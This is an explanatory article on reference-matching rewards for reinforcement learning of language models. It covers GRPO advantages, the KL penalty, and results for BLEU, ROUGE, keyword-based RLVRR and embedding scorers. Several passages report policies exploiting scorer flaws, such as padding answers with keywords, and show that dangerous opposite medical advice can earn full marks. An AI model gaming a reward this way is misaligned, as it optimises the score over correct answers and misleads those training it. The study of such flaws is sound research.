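# Reference-matching rewards for free-form answers in reinforcement learning

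## How a reference answer becomes a training reward

A reference-matching reward is a score for training a language model on questions that take sentences or paragraphs to answer. A human expert or a stronger model first writes a reference answer to each question. The model being trained then writes its own answers, and a program scores how closely each one agrees with the reference. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards, adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The idea comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check directly whether an answer is correct. Developers now apply it in medicine, law and general writing, where such checks mostly do not exist.

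### A question that string matching cannot score

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,212 questions that patients typed to an online clinic, and physicians wrote answers to 201 of them. One patient asked, "So what does the non reactive mean for the hep a igm". In a one-paragraph answer, the physician explained that IgM is a type of antibody against the hepatitis A virus, detectable when symptoms begin and for roughly three to six months afterwards, and that it may also show up in the first month after vaccination. The physician concluded that a non-reactive result means no acute or recent infection.

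Suppose a model replies that the blood test found no sign of a current or recent hepatitis A infection. This is correct and probably all the patient wanted to know, but an exact-match reward gives it zero because the text isn't identical to the reference. A reply that the patient has hepatitis A also gets zero, as does nearly everything else the model could write, so the reward provides no useful training signal.

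Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because a program can extract the final number and compare only that. Training in which the reward comes from a check against a known answer or a test is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The comparison can still fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a string check that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Many questions also have no final number. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in its exam data had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify, compared with 45.4% of questions drawn from many subjects.

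People who grade long answers against a reference accept different wording. *K-QA* breaks each physician's answer into about eight separate statements, marks the clinically essential ones, and counts how many of those a new answer conveys. The grading instructions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), another set of patient questions with physicians' replies, allow full marks for a concise, differently worded answer that covers the essential points. Both test finished models. To train on such comparisons, a developer has to turn each one into a number.

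### The training loop

The loop begins with a prompt, here the patient's question. The model being trained, usually called the policy, writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A comparer, the formula or model that computes the match, scores each answer against the reference, and that score is the reward. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another prompt. With most comparers, the reference affects the policy only through the scores.

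Much of the recent work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO treats the answers to one prompt as a group and turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage Aᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four sampled answers to the hepatitis question, with invented rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0, have a mean reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.283.

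| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No current or recent infection, with an explanation of IgM | 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.41 |
| "The test was negative", and nothing more | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains IgM but never interprets the result | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the patient they are infected | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.41 |

Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four, gives ±1.22. The update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last, while the two in the middle don't push it in either direction. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one step.

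In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer contains five good sentences and a false one but still scores above its group's average, the update reinforces the false sentence along with the rest. This matters little when answers are a few words long, but more as they get longer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ran the training loop on data whose answers average 185 words, with four samples per prompt.

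### Why a crude comparer can still teach

The formula uses only differences within a group. Suppose a stricter comparer gave the same four answers 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A comparer can therefore score everything too low, or score too high on one prompt and too low on the next, and still push the policy in the right direction, provided it ranks the answers to each prompt correctly. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped absolute scores. It used a language model to judge long research reports against each other in repeated tournaments, with no reference answer, and rewarded each report by its results. On a benchmark of such reports, this beat the strongest alternative reward by 4.52 points.

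Even when rewards rank the answers correctly, the update can push down the second-best one. With rewards of 0.9, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, that answer falls below the mean and gets an advantage of about −0.36. Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify trivial differences. Rewards of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39 give the highest- and lowest-scoring answers advantages of ±1.41, so four equally good answers whose scores differ only because of a synonym can drive as strong an update as four answers that differ a great deal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. One proposed variant omits the division, but it gives less weight to hard questions that the policy almost always fails.

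If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Exact matching would have this effect on the hepatitis question.

Comparers also make mistakes. A false negative is a correct answer that the comparer rejects or scores low, such as the one-sentence reply about hepatitis if the comparer marks it down for leaving out vaccination. A false positive is a wrong or poor answer that the comparer accepts or scores high. Gupta and Joshi analyze how random mistakes affect pass-or-fail rewards. If a comparer rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect comparer. Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant 0.1, leaving a weaker signal that still favors correct answers.

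Random mistakes by the comparer do less harm than mistakes that depend on something the policy can control, such as length or a stock opening phrase, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this distinction matters more than the raw error rate, but most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code, where only a short answer or a program is checked.

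### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Maximizing the reward alone invites the policy to exploit whatever the scorer gets wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for adding a second term to the objective, one that charges the policy for drifting away from the starting model, π₀, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and possible answers y, the policy π maximizes

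expected reward r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this objective for open-ended answers in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, with a reward computed from reference texts.

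The objective has an exact solution. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it in a few lines: require the probabilities to sum to one, using a Lagrange multiplier λ, and set the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero. That gives

r(x,y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) + 1) + λ = 0

and, solved for π,

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

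The formula is easiest to understand by comparing two answers. Suppose the starting model writes the thorough hepatitis answer (reward 0.8) once for every hundred times it writes "the test was negative" (reward 0.4). The optimum multiplies those odds by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.2, the factor is about 7.4, so the short answer is still more than 13 times as common as the thorough one. At β = 0.04, the factor is about 22,000, so the thorough answer is about 220 times as common as the short one. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, just as in GRPO.

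The result of training depends on the starting model as well as the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model can produce. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however well it would match the reference. In practice, the same is true of answers so rare that they are never sampled. The r in the formula is the comparer's score, including any errors, so a small β shifts the policy toward wrong answers that score highly as readily as toward good ones. A large β reduces both shifts.

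Published values of β are low. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Su and colleagues used 0.01. Both standardize the rewards first, so these values are not on the same scale as the β in the worked example. The formula also describes the result that training moves toward, which a short run may not reach.

### Four kinds of comparer

The simplest methods use formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with its reference. *EVA* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about videos and rewards its open-ended answers with the average of three ROUGE scores. Other methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Some of these measure the similarity of the two texts directly, while others, like the small scorer that Li and colleagues built, learn from human ratings how good an answer is compared with its reference. In a third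 approach, a language model reads both texts and judges whether they agree or, as in the long-form writing experiments of *R2-Write* (2026), how the new one compares in quality. The last approach needs no separate judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference text.

None of these can be measured against a perfect standard, because human judges also disagree. When three physicians judged whether model answers supported, contradicted or left open single claims taken from the paragraph-length *K-QA* references, any two of them agreed 83.2% of the time on average. GPT-4, given the same task, agreed with the physicians' majority 83.0% of the time.

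### Where references come from, and why developers use them

Expert references are expensive. The 201 answers in *K-QA* average 89 words, and they took about 400 hours of skilled work and cost roughly $26,000, or about two hours and $130 each. Su and colleagues avoided this cost by reusing answers that subject experts had already written for 638,000 college exam questions. Li and colleagues took some references from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms, others from web documents for which a language model had written a fitting prompt afterward, and others from an older OpenAI model. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini regenerate all the answers in a set of 100,000 instructions. Generating references with a model is by far the cheapest method, but it carries the model's errors into the reward.

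Reference answers can also train a model without reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the reference by raising the probability of each token in it. With a reference-matching reward, the policy instead writes its own answer, which is scored against the reference.

The established alternative for open-ended answers is a reward model, which learns from human or AI preferences to score answers, usually without a reference. It is typically trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Jiang and colleagues object that this takes a large number of pairs and that the resulting models often rely on superficial features, which the policy then exploits. With references, an annotator instead supplies one good answer per question, which can be used to score any number of samples. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*,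 Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) point to experimental protocols and literature reviews as work where experts recognize quality at a glance and examples may be easy to collect, but a reliable scoring rule is hard to write down.

A reference also makes the judge's job easier, because the judge can compare two texts instead of having to find the first mistake in an answer on its own. Su and colleagues had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, grade the same answers against expert references. Their agreement, corrected for chance, exceeded 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the college questions, where 1 is perfect. However, two models can agree and both be wrong, and the college questions were converted from multiple choice, so the references are mostly short. Jiang and colleagues raise the same problem with several earlier methods, whose developers had tested them on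 answers of around ten words.

At that length there is often only one right answer to match, but this is less often true of a paragraph. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of reward sources, that a single reference may cover only some of the acceptable answers. A second physician might well have answered the hepatitis question without mentioning vaccination, or have added advice on when to repeat the test.

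## Rewards based on shared words: BLEU, ROUGE and keyword matching

The oldest methods for comparing an answer with a reference count the words they share. These methods need no second model and take a few thousandths of a second per answer. Their apparent weakness is that they would score a second physician's reply by how much of the first physician's phrasing it reused. A 2025 experiment found that training on such a score worked almost as well as training on a reward model, while a 2026 experiment found it clearly worse.

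### How BLEU scores an answer

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the formula in 2002 for testing translation systems. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4:

BLEU = BP · exp( ¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) )

Here pₙ is the fraction of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Clipping limits the count for each n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a translation consisting of the word "the" seven times. If the reference contains "the" twice, p₁ is 2/7 instead of 7/7. The rest of the formula takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, so a single zero makes the score zero.

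Precision alone would favor fragments, because the answer "of the" gets perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase. The brevity penalty, BP, counteracts this. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

If the reference is "do not give aspirin to children with chickenpox", the opposite advice, "give aspirin to children with chickenpox", gets a BLEU score of about 0.72. Every n-gram in it occurs in the reference, so all four n-gram precisions are 1. The score is reduced only by the length penalty, exp(1 − 8/6), because the answer has six words and the reference has eight. The correct answer "avoid aspirin for any child who has varicella" shares one word with the reference but no word pairs, so it scores 0.

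| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| give aspirin to children with chickenpox | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| never give aspirin to children with chickenpox | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| avoid aspirin for any child who has varicella | 0 | 0.13 |

The middle row is perhaps the most worrying. Its answer is correct and matches the reference almost word for word, but it scores slightly below the dangerous one, because "never" breaks up a few n-grams while leaving out "do not" only makes the answer shorter.

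Training code usually includes smoothing, which keeps the score from falling to zero when no n-grams of a given length match. A common method adds one to every match count and every total. This raises the varicella answer's score to about 0.16 and gives "never give aspirin" 0.73, just above the 0.72 for the opposite advice.

Papineni and colleagues, who invented BLEU, knew it was unreliable on single sentences. They noted that it heavily penalizes "East Asian economy" if all the references read "economy of East Asia", and wrote that scores only need to match human judgment when averaged over a whole test set. They also computed the brevity penalty over the whole set, to allow individual sentences some freedom in length. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets its own score and brevity penalty, so both protections are lost. Training over thousands of updates averages out some errors, but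 only those that are more or less random.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of scores that Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed for summaries. The member that appears most often as a reward, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an answer of n words, recall is LCS/m and precision is LCS/n. With equal weight on the two, the score is

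ROUGE-L = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision)

The opposite advice about aspirin has an LCS of six words, so its recall is 6/8, its precision 6/6 and its score 0.86. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 while "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. Word order therefore affects the score, but a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim still gets half the maximum score.

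These scores are easier to defend when the output is short and leaves little room for rewording. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) trained a model to turn instructions for drones into formulas in a logic for timing constraints. BLEU was one of four terms in its GRPO reward, alongside a check that the formula is valid. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) used BLEU, METEOR (another word-matching score) and three versions of ROUGE as alternative rewards for answering questions about recorded speech. Training on one score mostly produced the best result on that score, usually at the expense of the others, although BLEU had the best average. A rise in the score used as the reward is therefore weak evidence of better answers. For long answers, the useful experiments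 judged the trained model in some other way.

### BLEU and human preferences

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked whether BLEU scores agree with human preferences. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers and vote for the better one. They had several strong models write reference answers, then counted how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the user's choice, which would happen half the time by chance.

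With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer achieved 65.1%, so BLEU captured a good deal more than length. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.7%. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the paper reports 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section. BLEU therefore trails the larger model by 1.4 to 3.4 points, and at this sample size each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With only a single reference from a strong model, BLEU still agreed with users more than 72% of the time.

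BLEU needs both n-gram precision and the brevity penalty, since neither reached high agreement alone. Its agreement with users was lower when the references differed more in length from the answers (a correlation of −0.78 across the models that wrote the references). Chang and colleagues suspect that long texts accumulate unmatched n-grams, which obscure the informative ones.

### Training on BLEU

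Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, each with one reference of at most 512 tokens. People wrote 45.2% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers had the starting model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores as the training set. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, sampling eight answers to each and using BLEU against the reference as the reward.

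For comparison, they also ran GRPO on the same prompts using rewards from the 8-billion-parameter reward model and, for two of the starting models, using random numbers as rewards. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks of general requests. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | BLEU reward | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
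| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | not run | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU produced most of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model, about three fifths of it on the smaller one, and slightly more on Llama (which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the 50,000 prompts). Random rewards produced no such improvement, which matters because earlier work had found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even on meaningless rewards. Supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps scored 45.8 on the 7B model, about the same as BLEU.

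The BLEU-trained 7B model wrote long answers on the benchmarks, averaging 686 tokens. On a set of creative tasks, it scored nearly as well as the one trained with the reward model (66.7 against 67.2), even though a single reference might be expected to hurt most on creative writing, where good answers have the least in common. The gap was wider for the 3B model (58.4 against 61.5).

Training on harder prompts worked better. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the 7B model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on randomly chosen ones, and 33.4 on the easiest, which was slightly below its starting score. Chang and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, as is usual in training for mathematics, and the average dropped from 45.3 to 38.6.

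Two further tests evaluated the answers themselves. The first used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. Its score combines the fraction of claims that the results support with whether the number of supported claims reaches the median number of claims per answer for that set of questions.

| Questions | BLEU reward | Reward model |
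| --- | --- | --- |
| FreshQA (200 questions) | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| LongFact (100) | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 54.2 | 50.5 |

On FreshQA the two models got the same score, but the BLEU-trained model wrote about half as much, and the search supported 63.9% of its claims, compared with 56.0% for the other. This is decent evidence that the BLEU-trained model didn't get its benchmark scores by inventing facts. With only 100 or 200 questions per set and a noisy checker, it isn't strong evidence that BLEU makes models more truthful. In one published example, the checker accepts the claim that a very old woman lived through the Great Depression, then rejects the same claim four claims later. VeriScore also doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question.

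In the second test, two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't helped set up the task or seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Stock openers such as "Certainly!" had been removed. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. For the second annotator, that means BLEU won or tied 63 pairs and lost 57, so if there were more than six ties, that annotator preferred answers from the model trained with a reward model more often. The two annotators agreed only modestly (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). "Roughly comparable" is a fair reading, but 120 pairs are too few to detect a small difference.

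### Why counting words can work

A formula that prefers the wrong advice about aspirin can still train a better model, partly because GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. An answer with the correct figure, 6.1 billion, scores only 0.18, but that is still higher than the 0.10 for a rambling answer with wrong figures.

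The ranking is often right because some parts of a good answer are hard to reword. Names, dates, quantities, technical terms and the features of a requested format tend to appear in the same form in any correct answer. In another of their examples, the user asks for a verdict on some financial advice as a JSON object. A JSON answer scores about three times as high as one that reaches the same verdict in plain prose.

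The starting models were also weak enough for a crude reward to improve them. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered a request for headlines about renewable energy with an unrelated programming exercise that had some Korean mixed in. Any score that separates relevant text from irrelevant text can teach a model to avoid this, and such failures are probably common among prompts with very low initial BLEU scores. The aspirin problem arises only when two sampled answers have similar wording but one contains a "not" that the other lacks. That may be fairly rare when a reasonably competent model answers general requests, but it would matter much more in medicine, where a single such answer can do harm.

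BLEU fails most clearly on mathematics. When Chang and colleagues broke down about 18,000 Chatbot Arena votes by subject, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute this to the many ways of writing equivalent expressions. BLEU can just as easily give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is "the train takes 3 hours to reach the city", the wrong answer "the train takes 5 hours to reach the city" scores about 0.60, while the correct answer "it arrives after 180 minutes" scores 0.

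A metric that better matches human preferences doesn't necessarily produce better training results. Averaging BLEU with the reward model's score matched users' preferences more often than either did alone. But as a reward, the combination scored 43.9 on the 1,000 hardest prompts, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone.

### Matching only the words that matter

BLEU gives "the" and "with" the same weight as "aspirin". Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), which scores only selected keywords and handles layout separately. A language model does the preparation once, before training:

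1. GPT-4o-mini reads the question, without the reference, and lists the key points that an answer must address.
2. It then reads the reference and picks out keywords of one or two words for each key point. Together these make up about 15% of the reference.
3. For style, it writes three to six small Python functions that return true or false, such as whether the answer's length falls within a certain range or whether it uses bullet points. Each function gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

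During training, a program searches each sampled answer for the keywords and lists them in the order in which they occur, repetitions included. It does the same for the reference and compares the two lists. For each key point, the score is

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list

The content reward is the average score over all key points, and the style reward is the total weight of the functions that return true. The final reward is the mean of the two. With several references (the main experiments used three), each key point's score is its highest across the references.

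Suppose the reference is "Do not give aspirin to children with chickenpox. It can cause Reye's syndrome, which damages the liver and brain." The keywords are aspirin, chickenpox, Reye's syndrome, liver and brain, and they all belong to a single key point.

| Answer | Content score |
| --- | --- |
| Don't give aspirin during chickenpox, because Reye's syndrome can injure the liver and brain. | 5/5 = 1 |
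| The same sentence, written twice | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Reye's syndrome can injure the liver and brain, so never give aspirin during chickenpox. | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| aspirin, chickenpox, Reye's syndrome, liver, brain | 5/5 = 1 |
| Give aspirin during chickenpox, because it prevents Reye's syndrome and protects the liver and brain. | 5/5 = 1 |

Dividing by the longer list penalizes repetition. Jiang and colleagues tested a reward without this penalty, the plain percentage of keywords present in an answer. The model learned to write very long answers to include more keywords, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it scored with no content reward.

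In the last three rows, a correct answer still loses credit for putting the reason first, while a bare list of keywords and the opposite advice still get full marks. The style checks would catch the bare list only in part, since its total reward would be 0.5 if it failed all of them. They wouldn't catch the opposite advice, which can have exactly the same layout as the reference and earn the full 1.0. Jiang and colleagues' evidence against this kind of exploitation is about length. Under their reward, answers grew longer early in training and then shortened, whereas under the reward model they kept growing.

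### RLVRR compared with other rewards

Jiang and colleagues ran GRPO with several rewards on the same 10,000 prompts, randomly drawn from a pool of open-ended instructions with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Answers could run to 1,024 tokens, so these are also results for long answers. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
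| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Probability of the reference text | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR came first with all three models. Most of its strength comes from the content score. Without the style checks, the 3B model still scored 28.3, close to the reward model's result. Using a single reference lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so the extra references don't explain RLVRR's lead over BLEU. RLVRR beat BLEU even with randomly chosen keywords. It scored 27.0 when the keywords were a random 15% of the reference's words, after dropping words like "the", and the rest of the method was unchanged.

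Keyword matching also worked better in mathematics than BLEU's results there would suggest. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with the RLVRR reward raised the 3B model's score on six mathematics benchmarks from 46.1 to 51.1, while training with an ordinary check of the final answer raised it to 51.9. The model also reached 51.9 when half the training data was mathematics problems with the ordinary check and half was open-ended prompts with RLVRR, and it lost little on open-ended requests (30.7).

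Training time doesn't differ much between these methods. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU scores answers up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model, but most of a training step goes into generating answers and updating the policy. Jiang and colleagues timed a full step at 122.4 seconds with either BLEU or RLVRR, about 7% less than the 131.6 seconds with a reward model. Preparing the references, keywords and style checks for RLVRR cost about $21.

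### Why the two studies disagree about BLEU

BLEU trailed the reward model by 1.3 points in the first study (44.6 against 45.9) and by 5 points in the second (23.8 against 28.8). Jiang and colleagues conclude that BLEU misses the content people care about and gives a noisy signal.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the first pair of numbers comes from a 7B model and the second from a 3B model. On the 3B model, BLEU achieved 61% of the reward model's improvement in the first study and 74% in the second, so by this rough measure it did better in the study that counts as evidence against it. On the 7B model, the shares were 89% and 78% respectively. These percentages are only a guide, because the studies use different benchmarks and the second study's average combines one score on a 1-to-10 scale with four on a 0-to-100 scale.

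Both studies used the first version of Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, with the same judge and opponent model, so their results for Qwen2.5-7B are more directly comparable.

| Study | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chang and colleagues | 16.2 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8.9 | 44.1 | 53.5 |

In the second study, BLEU training ended well above the first study's result, but training with the reward model gained even more. One likely reason is that the studies used different reward models, and the second study's may have been better. Chang and colleagues used one that ranked 11th on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, while Jiang and colleagues used a newer one from the same series that ranked first in September 2025.

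The choice of prompts may also explain part of the gap. The first study trained on the 5,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores and the second on a random sample. In a small experiment in the first study, using random prompts for training with BLEU lowered the score by 4.6 points. The reward model seemed less sensitive to which prompts were used. It did equally well on the prompts with the lowest BLEU scores and on those with the lowest reward-model scores, although Chang and colleagues didn't report a run with random prompts. The second study also used half the learning rate and a batch four times as large, so it made at most half as many updates. That applied to every reward in the study, so it explains the gap only if BLEU needs more updates than a reward model. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than a rival's. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time,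 so their relative importance is a matter of judgment, but the newer reward model and the random prompts look like the main ones.

The Llama results suggest a limit to BLEU that doesn't appear in either set of Qwen results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already received its developer's full training for conversation. Training with BLEU lowered its average score from 40.9 to 39.4, while training with the newer reward model raised it to 44.3. BLEU still carried considerable information, since random rewards wrecked the same model, but it no longer led to better answers. In the two studies, BLEU clearly succeeded only with models that had little or no such training and often failed to answer the question at all.

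## Rewards based on embeddings and trained similarity scorers

A word-matching reward gives no credit for "varicella" where the reference has "chickenpox". A reward based on embeddings can give some credit, because embeddings represent words with related meanings as similar numbers. The reward can come from a fixed formula for the similarity of two embeddings or from a small scoring model trained on ratings. In the most direct comparison on long answers, training with the formula made models worse and training with the small scoring model made them much better, according to ratings from a language model judge. Two other studies got useful results with the same formula, probably because their references were better.

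### Cosine similarity and BERTScore

The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is their cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

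One embedding for a whole answer loses a lot of detail. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a finer comparison, which they tested on translations and image captions. An encoder, a language model that reads text without generating any, produces an embedding for each token that also reflects the words around it. The formula then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

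- Recall is the average, over the tokens of the reference, of the highest cosine with any token in the answer.
- Precision is the average, over the tokens of the answer, of the highest cosine with any token in the reference.
- F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as ROUGE-L.

The BERTScore paper gives the example reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the latter means nearly the same as the reference. BERTScore can pair "consumers" with "people", "prefer" with "like" and "imported" with "foreign". If those pairs had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 (invented values), and the two occurrences of "cars" had 0.95, recall would be the average of the four, 0.875. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

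Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b and replace each score s with (s − b)/(1 − b). They did this only to make scores easier to read, and it doesn't change any ranking. It also doesn't affect GRPO when BERTScore is the only reward, because b and 1 − b cancel out of the advantages.

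### Why on-topic answers get nearly the same score

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, measured how much of a similarity score reflects the content of an answer. They had five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 opinion questions from Reddit in under 50 words, then scored the answers against Reddit users' replies. As a baseline, they scored each set of replies against an answer to a different question.

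| Measure | Unrelated answers | Real answers, range across the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of whole-text embeddings | 0.047 | 0.286–0.292 |
| BERTScore F1, raw | 0.843 | 0.853–0.866 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 0.138 | 0.198–0.266 |

Krishnappa and colleagues found that cosine similarity separated real answers from unrelated ones by about two standard deviations, but differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations between any two models. BERTScore precision appeared to rank the models, with a largest gap of 0.63 standard deviations, but the ranking ran almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. After they adjusted for length, the gap fell to 0.09.

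The five models may have been about equally good, since three language model judges also separated them only weakly. The experiment also didn't compare several answers from the same model, as GRPO does. Still, if a reward mostly measures whether an answer is on topic, a model that already stays on topic can learn little from it.

Even statements that express different opinions can get similar scores. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compares survey responses with short statements that stand for the points on a rating scale. It reports that the raw cosines typically fall within a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, for example from 0.75 to 0.83. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have very similar embeddings although one can't replace the other in a factual answer. In its experiments, which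 compared pairs of instructions, counting shared words worked better than BERTScore or whole-text embeddings.

GRPO rescales reward differences within a group, so a narrow range isn't a problem in itself, but harmless differences in wording can outweigh errors. Suppose a reference has 200 tokens and an answer reproduces it except for one wrong number, which lowers that token's best match from 1 to 0.8. Recall falls by 0.2/200, or 0.001. A second answer has the right number but rewords ten other tokens, each of which loses 0.05, so its recall falls by 0.0025. If these two answers formed a group, GRPO would reinforce the one with the wrong number as strongly as if the gap were large. These values are invented, and a changed number would also slightly shift the embeddings of nearby words. A single "not" or a dosage counts for less in the average as the answer gets longer.

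### Subtracting the average explanation

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain its answers to questions from Italy's medical school entrance exam. The questions are multiple choice, and tutors had written a step-by-step explanation for each. Cosines between explanations were generally high, so the researchers subtracted a second cosine:

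R = 4 · [cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average)]

The "average" is the mean embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. The subtraction removes credit for merely sounding like an explanation. Suppose one answer has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference and 0.70 with the average, while a more generic answer has 0.86 and 0.80. The generic answer has the higher raw cosine with the reference, but its corrected reward is 0.24, compared with 0.60 for the first answer. BERTScore's rescaling cannot reverse the order in this way.

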